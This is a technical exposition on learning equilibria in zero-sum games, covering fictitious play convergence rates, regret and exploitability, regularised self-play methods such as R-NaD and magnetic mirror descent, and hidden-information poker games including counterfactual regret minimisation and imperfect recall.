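Robinson's proof guarantees a convergence rate of only $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ in a game with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, as Daskalakis and Pan explain in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*. For a ten-by-ten game, that is $t^{-1/18}$. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate was always $t^{-1/2}$. Daskalakis and Pan disproved this in 2014 for the case where players may break ties in whatever way slows convergence most. In their game, the row player wins 1 if both players choose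 the same one of $n$ options and 0 otherwise, and the rate can be as slow as $t^{-1/n}$. They build the slow run for $n$ options by embedding a slow run for $n-1$ options inside it, and each embedding relies on ties.

Fictitious play can converge slowly even without ties. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) gives a ten-by-ten game with no ties after the first step in which the rate is $t^{-1/3}$. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) then proved that the rate can be $t^{-1/k}$ for any whole number $k \geq 2$, in a game with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ strategies per player. The construction, which has been checked in the proof assistant Lean, starts from rock-paper-scissors and repeatedly adds strategies that reset the players' relative scores, so that a long stretch of the smaller game's play can repeat at a higher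 exploitability. Halving the exploitability takes 16 times as many rounds with 20 strategies per player ($k = 4$) and 256 times as many with 76 ($k = 8$).

Fictitious play always approaches zero exploitability, but no single power of $t$ describes how fast. In some families of games, it does converge at the rate Karlin expected. Abernethy and colleagues mention generalised rock-paper-scissors games, provided both players start alike and break ties by the same rule.

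### An average that reaches equilibrium and keeps moving

Robinson's theorem says that the averages approach the set of equilibria. If that set contains more than one point, the averages can keep moving within it. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, gives this example, with the row player's payoffs:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
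| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

If the row player chooses top with probability $p$, its expected payoffs against the three columns are $p$, $1-p$ and 1/4. Any $p$ from 1/4 to 3/4 therefore guarantees the row player the game's value, 1/4. The column player's only equilibrium strategy is right.

Suppose the row player's average is inside this range and top has the better record. The column player responds with right, which gives both rows the same payoff, so top stays ahead and the row player keeps choosing it. The average drifts up until it passes 3/4, where middle becomes the column player's best response. A few rounds of middle put bottom ahead, and the average drifts down towards 1/4, where the reverse happens.

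These sweeps take longer and longer. Bringing the row player's average from 3/4 down to 1/4 by playing only bottom triples the total number of rounds. The column player deviates from right for only a few rounds per sweep, so exploitability still tends to zero. But the row player's average strategy keeps moving between 1/4 and 3/4 for as long as the players continue.

Moon proves that no tie-breaking rule can prevent this. The theorem applies when neither player has a strictly dominated strategy (one that some other strategy always does better than), one player's equilibria fill a region of full dimension, and every equilibrium in that region uses all of that player's strategies. The player's average must also start outside the region, as it does when there is no record yet. The drift described above keeps the average from settling inside the region. Moon uses a counting argument to rule out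 settling on the edge. An average that settled there would require the player to use every strategy regularly, but each deviation by the opponent favours some of the player's strategies over others, and those that fall behind take longer and longer to catch up.

The theorem covers a special class of games. Its conditions imply that the opponent has a strategy that gives the same payoff against every strategy, as right does here, and a game with randomly drawn payoffs almost always has just one equilibrium. But the example shows that waiting for the average strategy to stop changing is an unreliable stopping rule, because the average can keep moving forever even after its exploitability is negligible.

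### Regret and the average strategy

Many other learning methods share fictitious play's pattern, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the players use strategies $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ over $T$ rounds. A player's regret is the extra amount that the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have earned against the same opposing strategies:

$$R_1 = \max_x \sum_t x^\top A y_t - \sum_t x_t^\top A y_t, \qquad R_2 = \sum_t x_t^\top A y_t - \min_y \sum_t x_t^\top A y.$$

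When we add the two regrets, the payoffs that the players actually received cancel. Write $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the average strategies. The sum of the $y_t$ is $T\bar y$ and the sum of the $x_t$ is $T\bar x$, so

$$\frac{R_1 + R_2}{T} = \max_i \,(A\bar y)_i - \min_j \,(\bar x^\top A)_j = E(\bar x, \bar y).$$

The exploitability of the average strategies equals the sum of the players' average regrets, so it tends to zero if both players' total regrets grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Standard regret-minimising methods keep total regret to roughly $\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ rounds against any opponent, which gives the $t^{-1/2}$ rate that Karlin hoped for. Daskalakis and Pan mention methods that reach $(\log t)/t$. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the basis of many poker programs, minimises regret at each decision point.

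Fictitious play does not guarantee low regret against an arbitrary opponent. Someone who knows the rule can predict every move and win every round, so the player's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds $T$. Robinson's theorem assumes that both players follow the rule.

In the four-strategy game, a learner that cycles through rock, paper and scissors against a copy of itself earns 0 every round, whereas the fourth strategy would have earned 1/4. Each player's average regret is 1/4, and the average strategy, an equal mix of the three throws, has an exploitability of 1/2, which agrees with the formula. Averaging a cycle therefore doesn't always give an equilibrium. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the same cycle leaves no regret after every third round, and the average strategy is then exactly the equilibrium.

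In both games, every individual strategy in the cycle has exploitability 2, which can't be seen from the regrets. In general, the exploitability of the average is almost no guide to that of the latest strategy. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, replacing the last round's strategies with any others changes the exploitability of the average by at most $4/T$, because that round has weight $1/T$ in each average. After 1,000 rounds that is 0.004, while the exploitability of the latest pair could go from 0 to 2.

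A trainer who relies on the average of the strategies from training has to be able to play that average. Averaging the weights of several neural networks doesn't average their strategies, so the trainer must either store the old networks and draw one at random for each game, or train another network to imitate the mixture, which introduces errors. If a method's latest strategy converges to an equilibrium, the trainer can play it directly and needs neither step.

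### Pulling the learner towards a reference

Regularised self-play subtracts a penalty from each player's payoff for moving away from a reference strategy. In the model of gradual learning above, a small pull towards uniform play is enough to end the cycling. Abe, Sakamoto and Iwasaki (2022), in *Mutation-Driven Follow the Regularized Leader for Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Games*, add a term to the replicator equation that moves each probability $x_i$ towards its reference value $c_i$ at rate $\mu(c_i - x_i)$. With uniform references in rock-paper-scissors, the logarithm of the product $rps$ then changes at the rate

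$$\mu\left(\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac1r + \frac1p + \frac1s\right) - 3\right).$$

The reciprocals of the three probabilities sum to at least 9, and to exactly 9 only when the probabilities are equal. The product of the probabilities therefore rises until it reaches 1/27, and the latest strategy spirals in to the equilibrium.

Magnetic mirror descent applies the same idea in discrete steps. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, describe the method and build on it. In a matrix game, let $q = Ay_t$ be the payoffs of the row player's pure strategies against the opponent's current strategy, and let $\rho$ be the reference. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(x \,\|\, \rho) = \sum_i x_i \ln (x_i/\rho_i)$, which is zero when $x = \rho$ and grows as they separate. The next strategy is the $x$ that maximises

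$$\eta\,\big(x^\top q - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(x \,\|\, \rho)\big) - \mathrm{KL}(x \,\|\, x_t).$$

The first term favours high payoffs, the second keeps the strategy near the reference, and the third keeps the step small. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

### Why a fixed reference gives a shifted answer

When this process stops, $x_{t+1} = x_t = x$, and the condition for a maximum reduces to

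$$x_i \;\propto\; \rho_i \, e^{q_i/\alpha}.$$

Suppose the reference gives every strategy positive probability, as the uniform reference does. Then $x$ does too. If the final pair were an equilibrium, every strategy would have to be a best response, so all the $q_i$ would be equal and $x$ would equal $\rho$. The same holds for the other player, so the stopping point is an equilibrium only if the reference already was one. Abe and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their method and show that its stopping point has an exploitability of at most $2\mu$.

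The size of the shift can be calculated in the four-strategy game, where the equilibrium is to play only the fourth strategy. That strategy earns 1/4 more than the three throws do on average, however often it is played. When the reference is uniform, the three throws get equal probabilities by symmetry, and the formula makes the fourth strategy $e^{1/(4\alpha)}$ times as likely as each of them.

| Penalty strength $\alpha$ | Probability of the fourth strategy | Exploitability |
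|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.538 | 0.231 |
| 0.1 | 0.802 | 0.099 |
| 0.05 | 0.980 | 0.010 |

A weaker penalty shifts the stopping point less. A player there can gain at most $\alpha \ln(1/\rho_i)$ by switching to strategy $i$, since otherwise switching would have been worth the penalty. But a weaker penalty also does less to stop the cycling. Yu and colleagues gradually reduced $\alpha$ in two-player, three-card Kuhn poker while estimating payoffs from sampled games. Exploitability fell at first, then rose and diverged as the penalty became small.

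### Moving the reference

The trainer can instead keep the penalty strong and move the reference. Once the learner has settled, the trainer makes the learner's current strategy the new reference and starts again. In the four-strategy game with $\alpha = 0.1$, each round multiplies the ratio of the fourth strategy's probability to each throw's by about 12. Exploitability is 0.099 after the first round, 0.010 after the second and 0.0008 after the third.

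R-NaD (regularised Nash dynamics) works this way and is the basis of DeepNash, a program that plays the hidden-information board game Stratego at expert level. Yu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the procedure, which solves each round exactly, reaches an equilibrium. Their proof has two main steps:

- If a round ends where it began, the strategies equal the reference. The penalty has its minimum there and so exerts no pull, which means the players are content with the original payoffs and the pair is an equilibrium.
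- Otherwise, the distance to every equilibrium falls by at least the distance moved in that round. The total movement is therefore limited, so the moves shrink to nothing, and the strategies approach a single equilibrium.

Fictitious play lacks this last property in Moon's example. But the theorem requires an equilibrium in the interior of the region where the penalty is well behaved. With the Kullback–Leibler penalty, this means an equilibrium that gives every strategy positive probability, which many games lack.

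NashPG, the practical algorithm of Yu and colleagues, replaces the exact solutions with policy-gradient training, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a network's action probabilities to raise its score. It runs a fixed number of updates per round and applies the penalty separately at each decision. The proof does not hold under these changes, and the paper gives no guarantee for NashPG.

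Savcı's GARIP uses the running average of the learner's own past strategies as the reference, so that the reference moves at every step. Each update takes a step towards higher payoffs and then mixes the result with a small share $\beta$ of the running average. Savcı proves that this converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium that uses every strategy. Convergence from other starting points is a conjecture. The latest strategies in Savcı's matrix games had these exploitabilities after 5,000 steps, with each method at its default settings:

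| Method | Reference | Rock-paper-scissors | Random 10 × 10 game | Random 12 × 6 game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | None | 1.999 | 2.522 | 2.101 |
| Magnetic mirror descent | Fixed, uniform | 0.0000 | 0.1207 | 0.1400 |
| R-NaD | Reset periodically | 0.0012 | 0.0944 | 0.0617 |
| GARIP | Running average | 0.0003 | 0.0028 | 0.0052 |

Magnetic mirror descent scores perfectly in rock-paper-scissors because its uniform reference is already the equilibrium. In the random games, which are a fairer test, it stops well short of equilibrium. R-NaD's scores depend heavily on its settings, and Savcı found that it matched GARIP once tuned.

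The reference also determines which equilibrium the learner reaches. Kuhn poker has a family of equilibria in which the first player bluffs with the jack, the lowest card, at any probability from 0 to 1/3. Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, found that training from a uniform reference with periodic resets consistently led to a bluffing probability of about 0.18, near the most random equilibrium. Starting from a chosen equilibrium as the reference usually led back to that one. Across five small games, the average error in the chosen probability was 0.007.

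### Results on Kuhn and Leduc poker

Savcı also compared these methods on Kuhn poker, using small neural networks, and on Leduc poker, using tables of probabilities. The scores are exact sums of both players' gains:

| Method | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play without a reference | 0.373 | 0.741 |
| Magnetic mirror descent | 0.538 | 0.552 |
| R-NaD | 0.301 | 0.227 |
| GARIP | 0.076 | 0.074 |

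These figures describe the average strategies, but regularisation is meant to make the latest strategy converge. The table can't show whether the latest strategies would have been safe to play. Averaging can hide cycling, which may explain why self-play without a reference beat magnetic mirror descent on Kuhn poker. Simple methods also did well on this measure. Fictitious play reached 0.043 on Kuhn poker. Counterfactual regret minimisation reached 0.116 on Leduc poker after 3,000 iterations, and its exploitability would have fallen further with more.

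The settings matter as much as the method. Savcı used default settings throughout and expects tuning to close much of R-NaD's gap. But in a separate sweep on Leduc poker, 64% of GARIP's settings brought exploitability below 0.1 and none of R-NaD's did. Leal's runs on Kuhn poker, which also reset the reference periodically, reached a median exploitability of about 0.001, roughly 300 times lower than Savcı's R-NaD. But Leal used exact payoffs and a table of probabilities, and reported the best snapshot from each run. When Leal held the reference fixed at a non-equilibrium strategy, exploitability stayed between 0.08 and 0.25 across the small games, as the stopping condition predicts.

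Yu and colleagues tested NashPG, R-NaD and magnetic mirror descent with neural networks trained on sampled games. NashPG did about as well as the others on Kuhn poker and at least as well on Leduc poker. All three did worst when the penalty was very weak or very strong. A weak penalty left them vulnerable to sampling noise, while a strong one made magnetic mirror descent settle further from equilibrium and slowed the other two. Yu and colleagues also replaced R-NaD's update rule with NashPG's. This worsened performance in some of the smallest games but improved it considerably in larger ones, so R-NaD's weakness in large games seems to come more from its update rule than from the way it uses the reference.

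Fictitious play's results on Kuhn poker depend heavily on the details. In a simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), its exploitability was stuck at 0.33 after 2,000 iterations, compared with Savcı's 0.043. The survey points out that Robinson's theorem applies to a game written as a matrix of complete plans, which isn't how programs usually store a poker strategy.

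### When the gradient vanishes

A trainer may notice that the updates have shrunk to almost nothing and conclude that training has converged. For the most common kind of policy, this is weak evidence of equilibrium. A softmax policy stores a number $\theta_i$ for each action and plays action $i$ with probability $p_i = e^{\theta_i}/\sum_j e^{\theta_j}$. If action $i$ earns $q_i$ against the current opponent and the policy earns $\bar q$ on average, the gradient of the policy's payoff with respect to $\theta_i$ is

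$$p_i\,(q_i - \bar q).$$

Suppose both players always throw rock. The gradient is zero for paper and scissors because $p_i = 0$, and for rock because $q_i = \bar q$. Neither player's policy changes, yet each could gain 1 by switching to paper, so the pair's exploitability is 2. By the same argument, every pair of pure strategies in every game is a stationary point. In rock-paper-scissors, all nine such pairs have exploitability 2.

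A softmax policy reaches a probability of exactly zero only in the limit, but its gradient can be tiny far from equilibrium well before that. If both players throw rock with probability 0.998 and the other two with probability 0.001 each, every component of the gradient is smaller than 0.001 in magnitude, while the exploitability is 1.994, close to the maximum of 2. A rule that stopped training once the gradient fell below 0.001 would stop here.

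The players would eventually move away from rock, because paper does better and its probability grows. But plain gradient ascent multiplies paper's advantage by paper's tiny probability, so paper needs about 650 units of training time to become as common as rock, where one unit is 100 steps of size 0.01. The replicator equation leaves this factor out of the update to $\theta_i$, and paper catches up in about 7 units. However, a strategy with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero under the replicator equation.

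When the gradient is zero, all the actions a player uses with positive probability earn the same amount, so neither player can gain by switching among them. The two strategies are therefore an equilibrium of the restricted game that contains only those actions. If both players use every action, they are also an equilibrium of the full game. Otherwise the trainer must check whether any unused action would earn more, as double oracle does when it searches for a best response in every round.

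With a fixed reference, the gradient of the penalised payoff is zero at the shifted point, which is not an equilibrium. In the four-strategy game with $\alpha = 0.1$, exploitability there is 0.099. With a moving reference, a learner can appear to have settled because its strategy matches the reference. Savcı saw this in GARIP when the share $\beta$ of the running average was too large. The latest strategy and the average became nearly identical, and exploitability stopped falling at around 0.1, while the same method without the reference reached about $10^{-7}$ on the same games. The largest share that avoided this fell from 0.2 with six strategies per player to 0.02 with twelve. Savcı's proof that GARIP's fixed points are equilibria covers only those that use every strategy, so a run that has truly stopped away from equilibrium must have driven some probabilities to zero.

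## Hidden information, memory and mixing

The proofs so far treat a strategy as a complete plan chosen before the game, or a random draw among such plans. Poker programs usually store a probability for each action in each situation the player can recognise. If players remember everything they have seen and done, the two kinds of strategy are interchangeable, and some strategy of the kind programs store has zero exploitability. If players forget, there may be no such strategy, in which case training cannot bring exploitability to zero.

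### A game with one hidden card

In a small poker game, each player puts 1 in the pot. The first player draws and looks at a card, which is equally likely to be high or low. They can fold and lose 1, or bet another 1. The second player doesn't see the card. After a bet, they can fold and lose 1, or call. If they call, the first player wins 2 with a high card and loses 2 with a low one.

The second player may face a bet in two situations, one for each card, and can't tell them apart, so they form one information set. The first player has two information sets, one for each card. A behaviour strategy gives the probability of each action at each information set. Here the second player's strategy is one number, the probability of calling, and the first player's is two numbers, the probabilities of betting with each card.

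The same game as a matrix, with the first player's payoffs averaged over the two cards, looks like this:

| | Call | Fold |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet with either card** | 0 | 1 |
| **Bet with high, fold with low** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Fold with high, bet with low** | −3/2 | 0 |
| **Fold with either card** | −1 | −1 |

At equilibrium, the first player always bets with a high card and bluffs with a low one a third of the time, and the second player calls two-thirds of the time. The first player then wins 1/3 per game on average.

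A best response must use the same strategy at every state in an information set. Against this first player, a bet comes from a high card three times as often as from a low one, so calling and folding both lose 1 on average, and both are best responses. Someone who could see the card would fold against a high card and call against a low one, winning 1/6 per game on average instead of losing 1/3. A tester who picked the best reply to each card separately would therefore report a gain of 1/2 for a pair that is an equilibrium. The maximum in the definition of exploitability must cover only strategies that a player can carry out with the information they have.

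The best reply also depends on what the first player does with the other card. The second player should fold if the first player never bluffs and call if the first player always bluffs.

### The matrix behind the game

Every finite game with hidden information has a matrix like this one, in which a pure strategy picks one action for each of a player's information sets. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) calls this matrix the induced normal form. The proof for pairs applies to a matrix of any size, so a pair of mixed strategies has zero exploitability exactly when it is an equilibrium. By von Neumann's theorem, at least one such pair exists.

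Each additional information set multiplies the number of plans. In Kuhn poker, each player has six information sets, two for each of the three cards, and two actions at each, which makes 2⁶ = 64 plans. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, counts 1,398 situations that a player can distinguish in Leduc poker and about 3 × 10¹⁴ in limit Texas hold'em.

### Perfect recall and Kuhn's theorem

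A player has perfect recall if they never forget what they have seen or done. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the condition that all histories, or courses of play, leading to the same information set contain the same sequence of the player's own information sets and actions. A poker player who remembers the betting and their own cards meets this condition.

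Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, for a player with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy and vice versa. Equivalent strategies give every possible ending the same probability, whatever the opponent does. In the card game, a player could choose "bet with either card" with probability 1/3 and "bet with high, fold with low" with probability 2/3. The equivalent behaviour strategy always bets with a high card and bets with a low one with probability 1/3.

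A mixed strategy can be converted to an equivalent behavioral strategy that, at each information set, plays each action with the probability that a plan drawn from the mixture chooses it, given that the plan could lead to that information set. Perfect recall makes this probability well defined because every history in the information set requires the same earlier actions from the player, so a plan is compatible with all of those histories or with none. If no plan in the mixture could lead to the information set, any rule there gives an equivalent strategy.

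If neither player can gain by switching to another behaviour strategy, the pair is by definition an equilibrium in behaviour strategies, so the proof that zero exploitability means equilibrium doesn't need Kuhn's theorem. The theorem implies that such a pair exists, because the players can convert the matrix game's mixed equilibrium into behaviour strategies. It also lets a trainer replace a mixture of plans with one behaviour strategy. Kuhn also proved the converse, that if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, the game has perfect recall. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) includes this converse in its statement of the theorem.

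### Averaging two policies

Suppose a player first chooses whether to stop or continue, and after continuing plays $x$ or $y$. Policy A always continues and then plays $x$. Policy B continues one time in ten and then plays $y$. A trainer wants a single policy equivalent to tossing a coin before each game and playing A or B to the end.

In 20 games, the coin picks each policy 10 times on average. Policy A continues in all 10 of its games and plays $x$. Policy B continues in one of its games and plays $y$. So 11 games reach the second decision, and the player chooses $x$ in 10 of them. The equivalent policy continues with probability 11/20 and then plays $x$ with probability 10/11.

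Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, give the general rule. If the mixture draws policy $k$ with probability $\lambda_k$, the probability of action $a$ at information set $s$ is

$$\sigma(s,a) \;\propto\; \sum_k \lambda_k\, r_k(s)\, \pi_k(s,a),$$

where $\pi_k(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $k$ plays $a$ at $s$, and $r_k(s)$ is the probability that its own earlier actions allow the game to reach $s$. In the example, $x$ has weight 1/2 × 1 and $y$ has weight 1/2 × 1/10, which gives 10 to 1.

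Averaging the action probabilities at each decision without these weights would give $x$ and $y$ a probability of 1/2 each. The player would then play $y$ in 11/40 of all games instead of 1/20. If an opponent won 1 each time the player chose $y$, the player's loss would rise from 0.05 to 0.275 per game. No mixture of A and B can produce this behaviour, because B plays $y$ in at most a tenth of games. The unweighted average is therefore outside the policy hull, and a low population exploitability doesn't guarantee that its exploitability is low. Fictitious play on a poker game also loses Robinson's guarantee if the program averages action probabilities without weights.

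Heinrich and Silver's neural fictitious self-play gives each past strategy the correct weight in the average without calculating it. One network learns a best response to the opponent's average strategy, and a second learns from recorded games to imitate the player's past best responses. If the recorded games came from A and B in equal numbers, they would contain ten examples of $x$ for each example of $y$, and the second network would learn to play $x$ with probability 10/11. In Leduc poker, the average strategy reached an exploitability of 0.06, measured as the average payoff of the two best responses. An exact version of fictitious play takes about 1,000 iterations to reach that level. When Heinrich and Silver kept only recent records instead of a sample from the whole run, training diverged.

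### The sequence form

The coin-toss mixture becomes an ordinary average if a policy is written as the probability of playing each sequence of the player's own actions:

| Sequence | Policy A | Policy B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 9/10 | 9/20 |
| Continue | 1 | 1/10 | 11/20 |
| Continue, then $x$ | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Continue, then $y$ | 0 | 1/10 | 1/20 |

This is the sequence form. Carminati and colleagues credit it to Romanovskii and its later rediscovery to von Stengel. The empty sequence must have probability 1, and at each information set the probabilities of the sequences that continue from there must add up to the probability of the sequence that leads there. In the last column, 1/2 and 1/20 add up to 11/20, and dividing 1/2 by 11/20 gives back the action probability of 10/11.

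When both players' strategies are in sequence form, the expected payoff is again $x^\top U y$, where $U$ holds the payoffs at the ends of the game, weighted by the probabilities of the deals. The formula for exploitability therefore stays the same, except that each maximum or minimum is now taken over sequence-form strategies. Linear programming can still find an equilibrium, and the problem is much smaller. A Kuhn poker player's strategy needs 13 numbers, one for the empty sequence and one for each of the two actions at six information sets, instead of probabilities for 64 plans.

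The sequence form relies on perfect recall. A player who forgets may reach the same information set by several different sequences, so the weights assigned to the actions there would have no single total to add up to.

### Mixing at each information set

PSRO draws a complete strategy before the game, which can require a very large population. *XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the first player chooses one of two tables, both players see the choice, and they play rock-paper-scissors there. The second player has nine plans, each specifying a throw for each table. Three of them are enough for an equilibrium strategy, in which the second player chooses rock, paper or scissors at random and uses it at whichever table the first player picks. But in 122 of 150 runs from random starting populations, PSRO added all nine.

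Extensive-form double oracle (XDO) instead lets players mix at each information set. Its restricted game allows an action at an information set if any member of the player's population would choose it there. Suppose one member plays rock at table 1 and paper at table 2, and another plays paper at table 1 and scissors at table 2. XDO lets the player combine rock at table 1 with scissors at table 2, which no mixture of the two members can do. By Kuhn's theorem, the restricted game also includes every mixture of the members, so the best strategy it allows is never more exploitable than the best one in the policy hull.

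Otherwise, XDO follows the same loop as double oracle, but it solves the restricted game only approximately. The stopping proof also applies, with actions in place of strategies. No response made only of allowed actions can beat an exact equilibrium of the restricted game, so a profitable response must use a new action at some information set.

XDO therefore needs at most as many rounds as there are information sets, counting the ends of the game. The bound for PSRO grows exponentially. Suppose a referee announces one of 10 copies of a matching game with three actions. XDO needs at most 6 rounds, however many copies there are, while the bound for PSRO is 2 × 3¹⁰ = 118,098. PSRO may finish much sooner than that, and its proven minimum in a slightly altered version of this game is 21 rounds. Zhang and Sandholm's later examples show that double oracle needs exponentially many rounds in some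 games.

In Leduc poker, XDO was less exploitable after 7 rounds than PSRO was after 150. However, XDO has to solve a larger restricted game in each round. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023) shows that the required accuracy, which tightens as XDO proceeds, can make total sampling exponential in the number of information sets. In a sequential version of Blotto, a game of dividing resources, XDO was still much more exploitable than the paper's own method after visiting over a million information sets.

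XDO should help most when an equilibrium mixes at many information sets but uses few of the available actions at each. McAleer and colleagues tested this on Leduc poker with 20 copies of every action. They used a neural version of XDO in which the player chooses, at each decision, which member of the population acts. It beat PSRO and neural fictitious self-play, but by a smaller margin than the exact version had in its tests, because solving the restricted game used much of the training experience.

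### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) keeps one behaviour strategy per player and runs a small learner at each information set. Each learner compares actions by their counterfactual value. For an information set $I$, this is

$$v(I) = \sum_{h \in I} \pi_{-i}(h)\, u(h),$$

where $u(h)$ is the player's expected payoff from history $h$ onwards, and $\pi_{-i}(h)$ is the probability that chance and the opponent's actions lead to $h$. The formula leaves out the player's own probability of getting there. The regret for an action in a given round is how much $v(I)$ would have risen if the player had always chosen that action at $I$. A common rule, regret matching, then plays each action in proportion to its total regret so far, ignoring negative totals.

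In the card game, suppose both players start by choosing every action with probability 1/2. The first player's regrets are:

| | Bet, round 1 | Fold, round 1 | Bet, round 2 | Fold, round 2 | Bet, total | Fold, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High card** | 5/8 | −5/8 | 0 | −3/2 | 5/8 | −17/8 |
| **Low card** | 1/8 | −1/8 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 3/8 |

After round 1, betting is the only action with positive regret for either card, so the first player always bets in round 2. The second player always calls because their regrets favour calling. Bluffing with a low card now loses 2, and the regret for folding rises. In round 3, the first player bluffs with probability (1/8)/(1/8 + 3/8) = 1/4, already close to the equilibrium probability of 1/3.

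These local regrets add up to the player's regret in the whole game. The best single plan in hindsight, betting with a high card and folding a low one, would have earned 3/4 over the two rounds. The player earned −1/4, so their regret is 1. The largest regret totals at the two information sets, 5/8 and 3/8, also add up to 1. Carminati and colleagues set out the general result that the overall regret is at most the sum of the positive local regrets over information sets that a single plan can reach.

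If every local regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, the overall regret does too. As with other regret-minimising methods, the exploitability of the average strategies then falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, with a multiplier that depends on the size of the game. The program must average the strategies in sequence form, using the weights from the 10/11 example.

CFR uses perfect recall in two places. First, the player's own probability of reaching an information set is the same for every history in it (D'Amico-Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Easy as ABCs*), so leaving it out rescales all the actions' values equally and doesn't change which action is best. Second, each player's information sets form a tree, so the best plan in hindsight can be built from the best choice at each information set, working back from the last decisions. This is why the overall regret splits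 into local ones.

### A player who forgets

Suppose an opponent secretly guesses left (L) or right (R). A player then moves twice, choosing L or R each time, and never knows whether they have already moved. The player wins 1 by playing LL when the guess was R, or RR when the guess was L, and gets 0 otherwise.

Both moves belong to one information set, so a behaviour strategy is a single number $p$, the probability of L. The player wins with probability $p^2$ if the guess was R and $(1-p)^2$ if it was L. The smaller of these is largest at $p = 1/2$, so the player can guarantee a winning probability of only 1/4. But if the opponent guesses R with probability $g$, a player who always chooses L wins with probability $g$, and one who always chooses R wins with probability $1-g$. One of these is at least 1/2, so the opponent can't keep the player's winning probability below 1/2.

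As in matching pennies without randomising, exploitability can't fall below the gap between the two players' guarantees, which is 1/4 in this game. No pair of behaviour strategies reaches zero exploitability, so the game has no equilibrium in behaviour strategies. A pair with zero exploitability would still be an equilibrium, but no such pair exists here.

The player could close the gap by tossing a coin before the game and using the result for both moves:

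| Player's strategy | Wins if the guess is L | Wins if the guess is R | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always L | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always R | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin at each move | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Toss one coin before the game | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last row shows a mixed strategy with no equivalent behaviour strategy. If both players may use mixed strategies, the game has an equilibrium with value 1/2. But the player must remember the coin toss, and Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that this is a form of memory, which defeats the purpose of studying players who forget.

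In population training, drawing a network and playing it to the end of the game supplies this memory. A population containing "always L" and "always R" can guarantee 1/2, although neither network remembers its own moves. If the opponent's population contains both guesses, population exploitability is zero. But L and R appear equally often in the records of these games, so a single network without memory, trained to imitate the draw, would learn to play each half the time, which guarantees only 1/4. For players who forget, replacing a population with one network can therefore lose the equilibrium even if the imitation is perfect.

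*Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall* (Wichardt, 2008) gives a game with no equilibrium in behaviour strategies. Tewolde and colleagues present a variation of it as a penalty shoot-out. The shooter chooses a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten the first choice, and can score only if the two choices match. This shooter knows which move is which, but the result is the same. With probabilities $p$ and $q$ of choosing left at the two moves, and the same 0 and 1 payoffs, the smaller of $pq$ and $(1-p)(1-q)$ is still at most 1/4.

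The usual proof that an equilibrium exists fails because a forgetful player can't always average two strategies. For example, the player can use "always L" or "always R", but not a strategy that gives LL half the time and RR half the time. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) attributes the failure to the conditions of Kakutani's theorem, which Nash's proof relies on, no longer holding.

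Payoffs also stop being linear in the player's probabilities. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis, 2026) describes a taxi driver who can't tell two junctions apart and turns left with probability $x$ at each. The expected payoff is $x^2 + 4x(1-x)$. Always turning left earns 1 and always turning right earns 0, but turning left with probability 2/3 earns 4/3 on average. A tester who checked only pure replies would therefore underestimate how much such a player could gain.

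### Tests that change one decision at a time

When a player forgets, low regret at each information set also no longer guarantees low overall regret. Suppose the shooter and the goalkeeper both choose sides at random with equal probability. At either of the shooter's decisions, left and right earn the same if the other decision stays random, so both local regrets are zero and CFR would never change this strategy. But choosing left at both decisions would score 1/2 instead of 1/4, so the overall regret is 1/4 per round.

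*On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) defines weaker kinds of equilibrium that always exist and that treat a forgetful player as several selves. The random shoot-out strategies are an equilibrium in this sense because changing any one decision while the others stay fixed cannot improve the result. A tester who varied one decision at a time would therefore measure zero exploitability, although the true value is 1/4.

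Forgetting is less harmful when players forget only their own past actions, as the shooter does. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) shows that best responses are then easy to compute. It also proves that an equilibrium in behaviour strategies exists exactly when the same game with perfect memory has an equilibrium in which each player acts the same way in all the situations they would confuse without it. In equilibrium, a shooter with perfect memory must choose each side half the time and then repeat the choice. The second move therefore depends on the first, so the condition fails and the forgetful game has no equilibrium in behaviour strategies.

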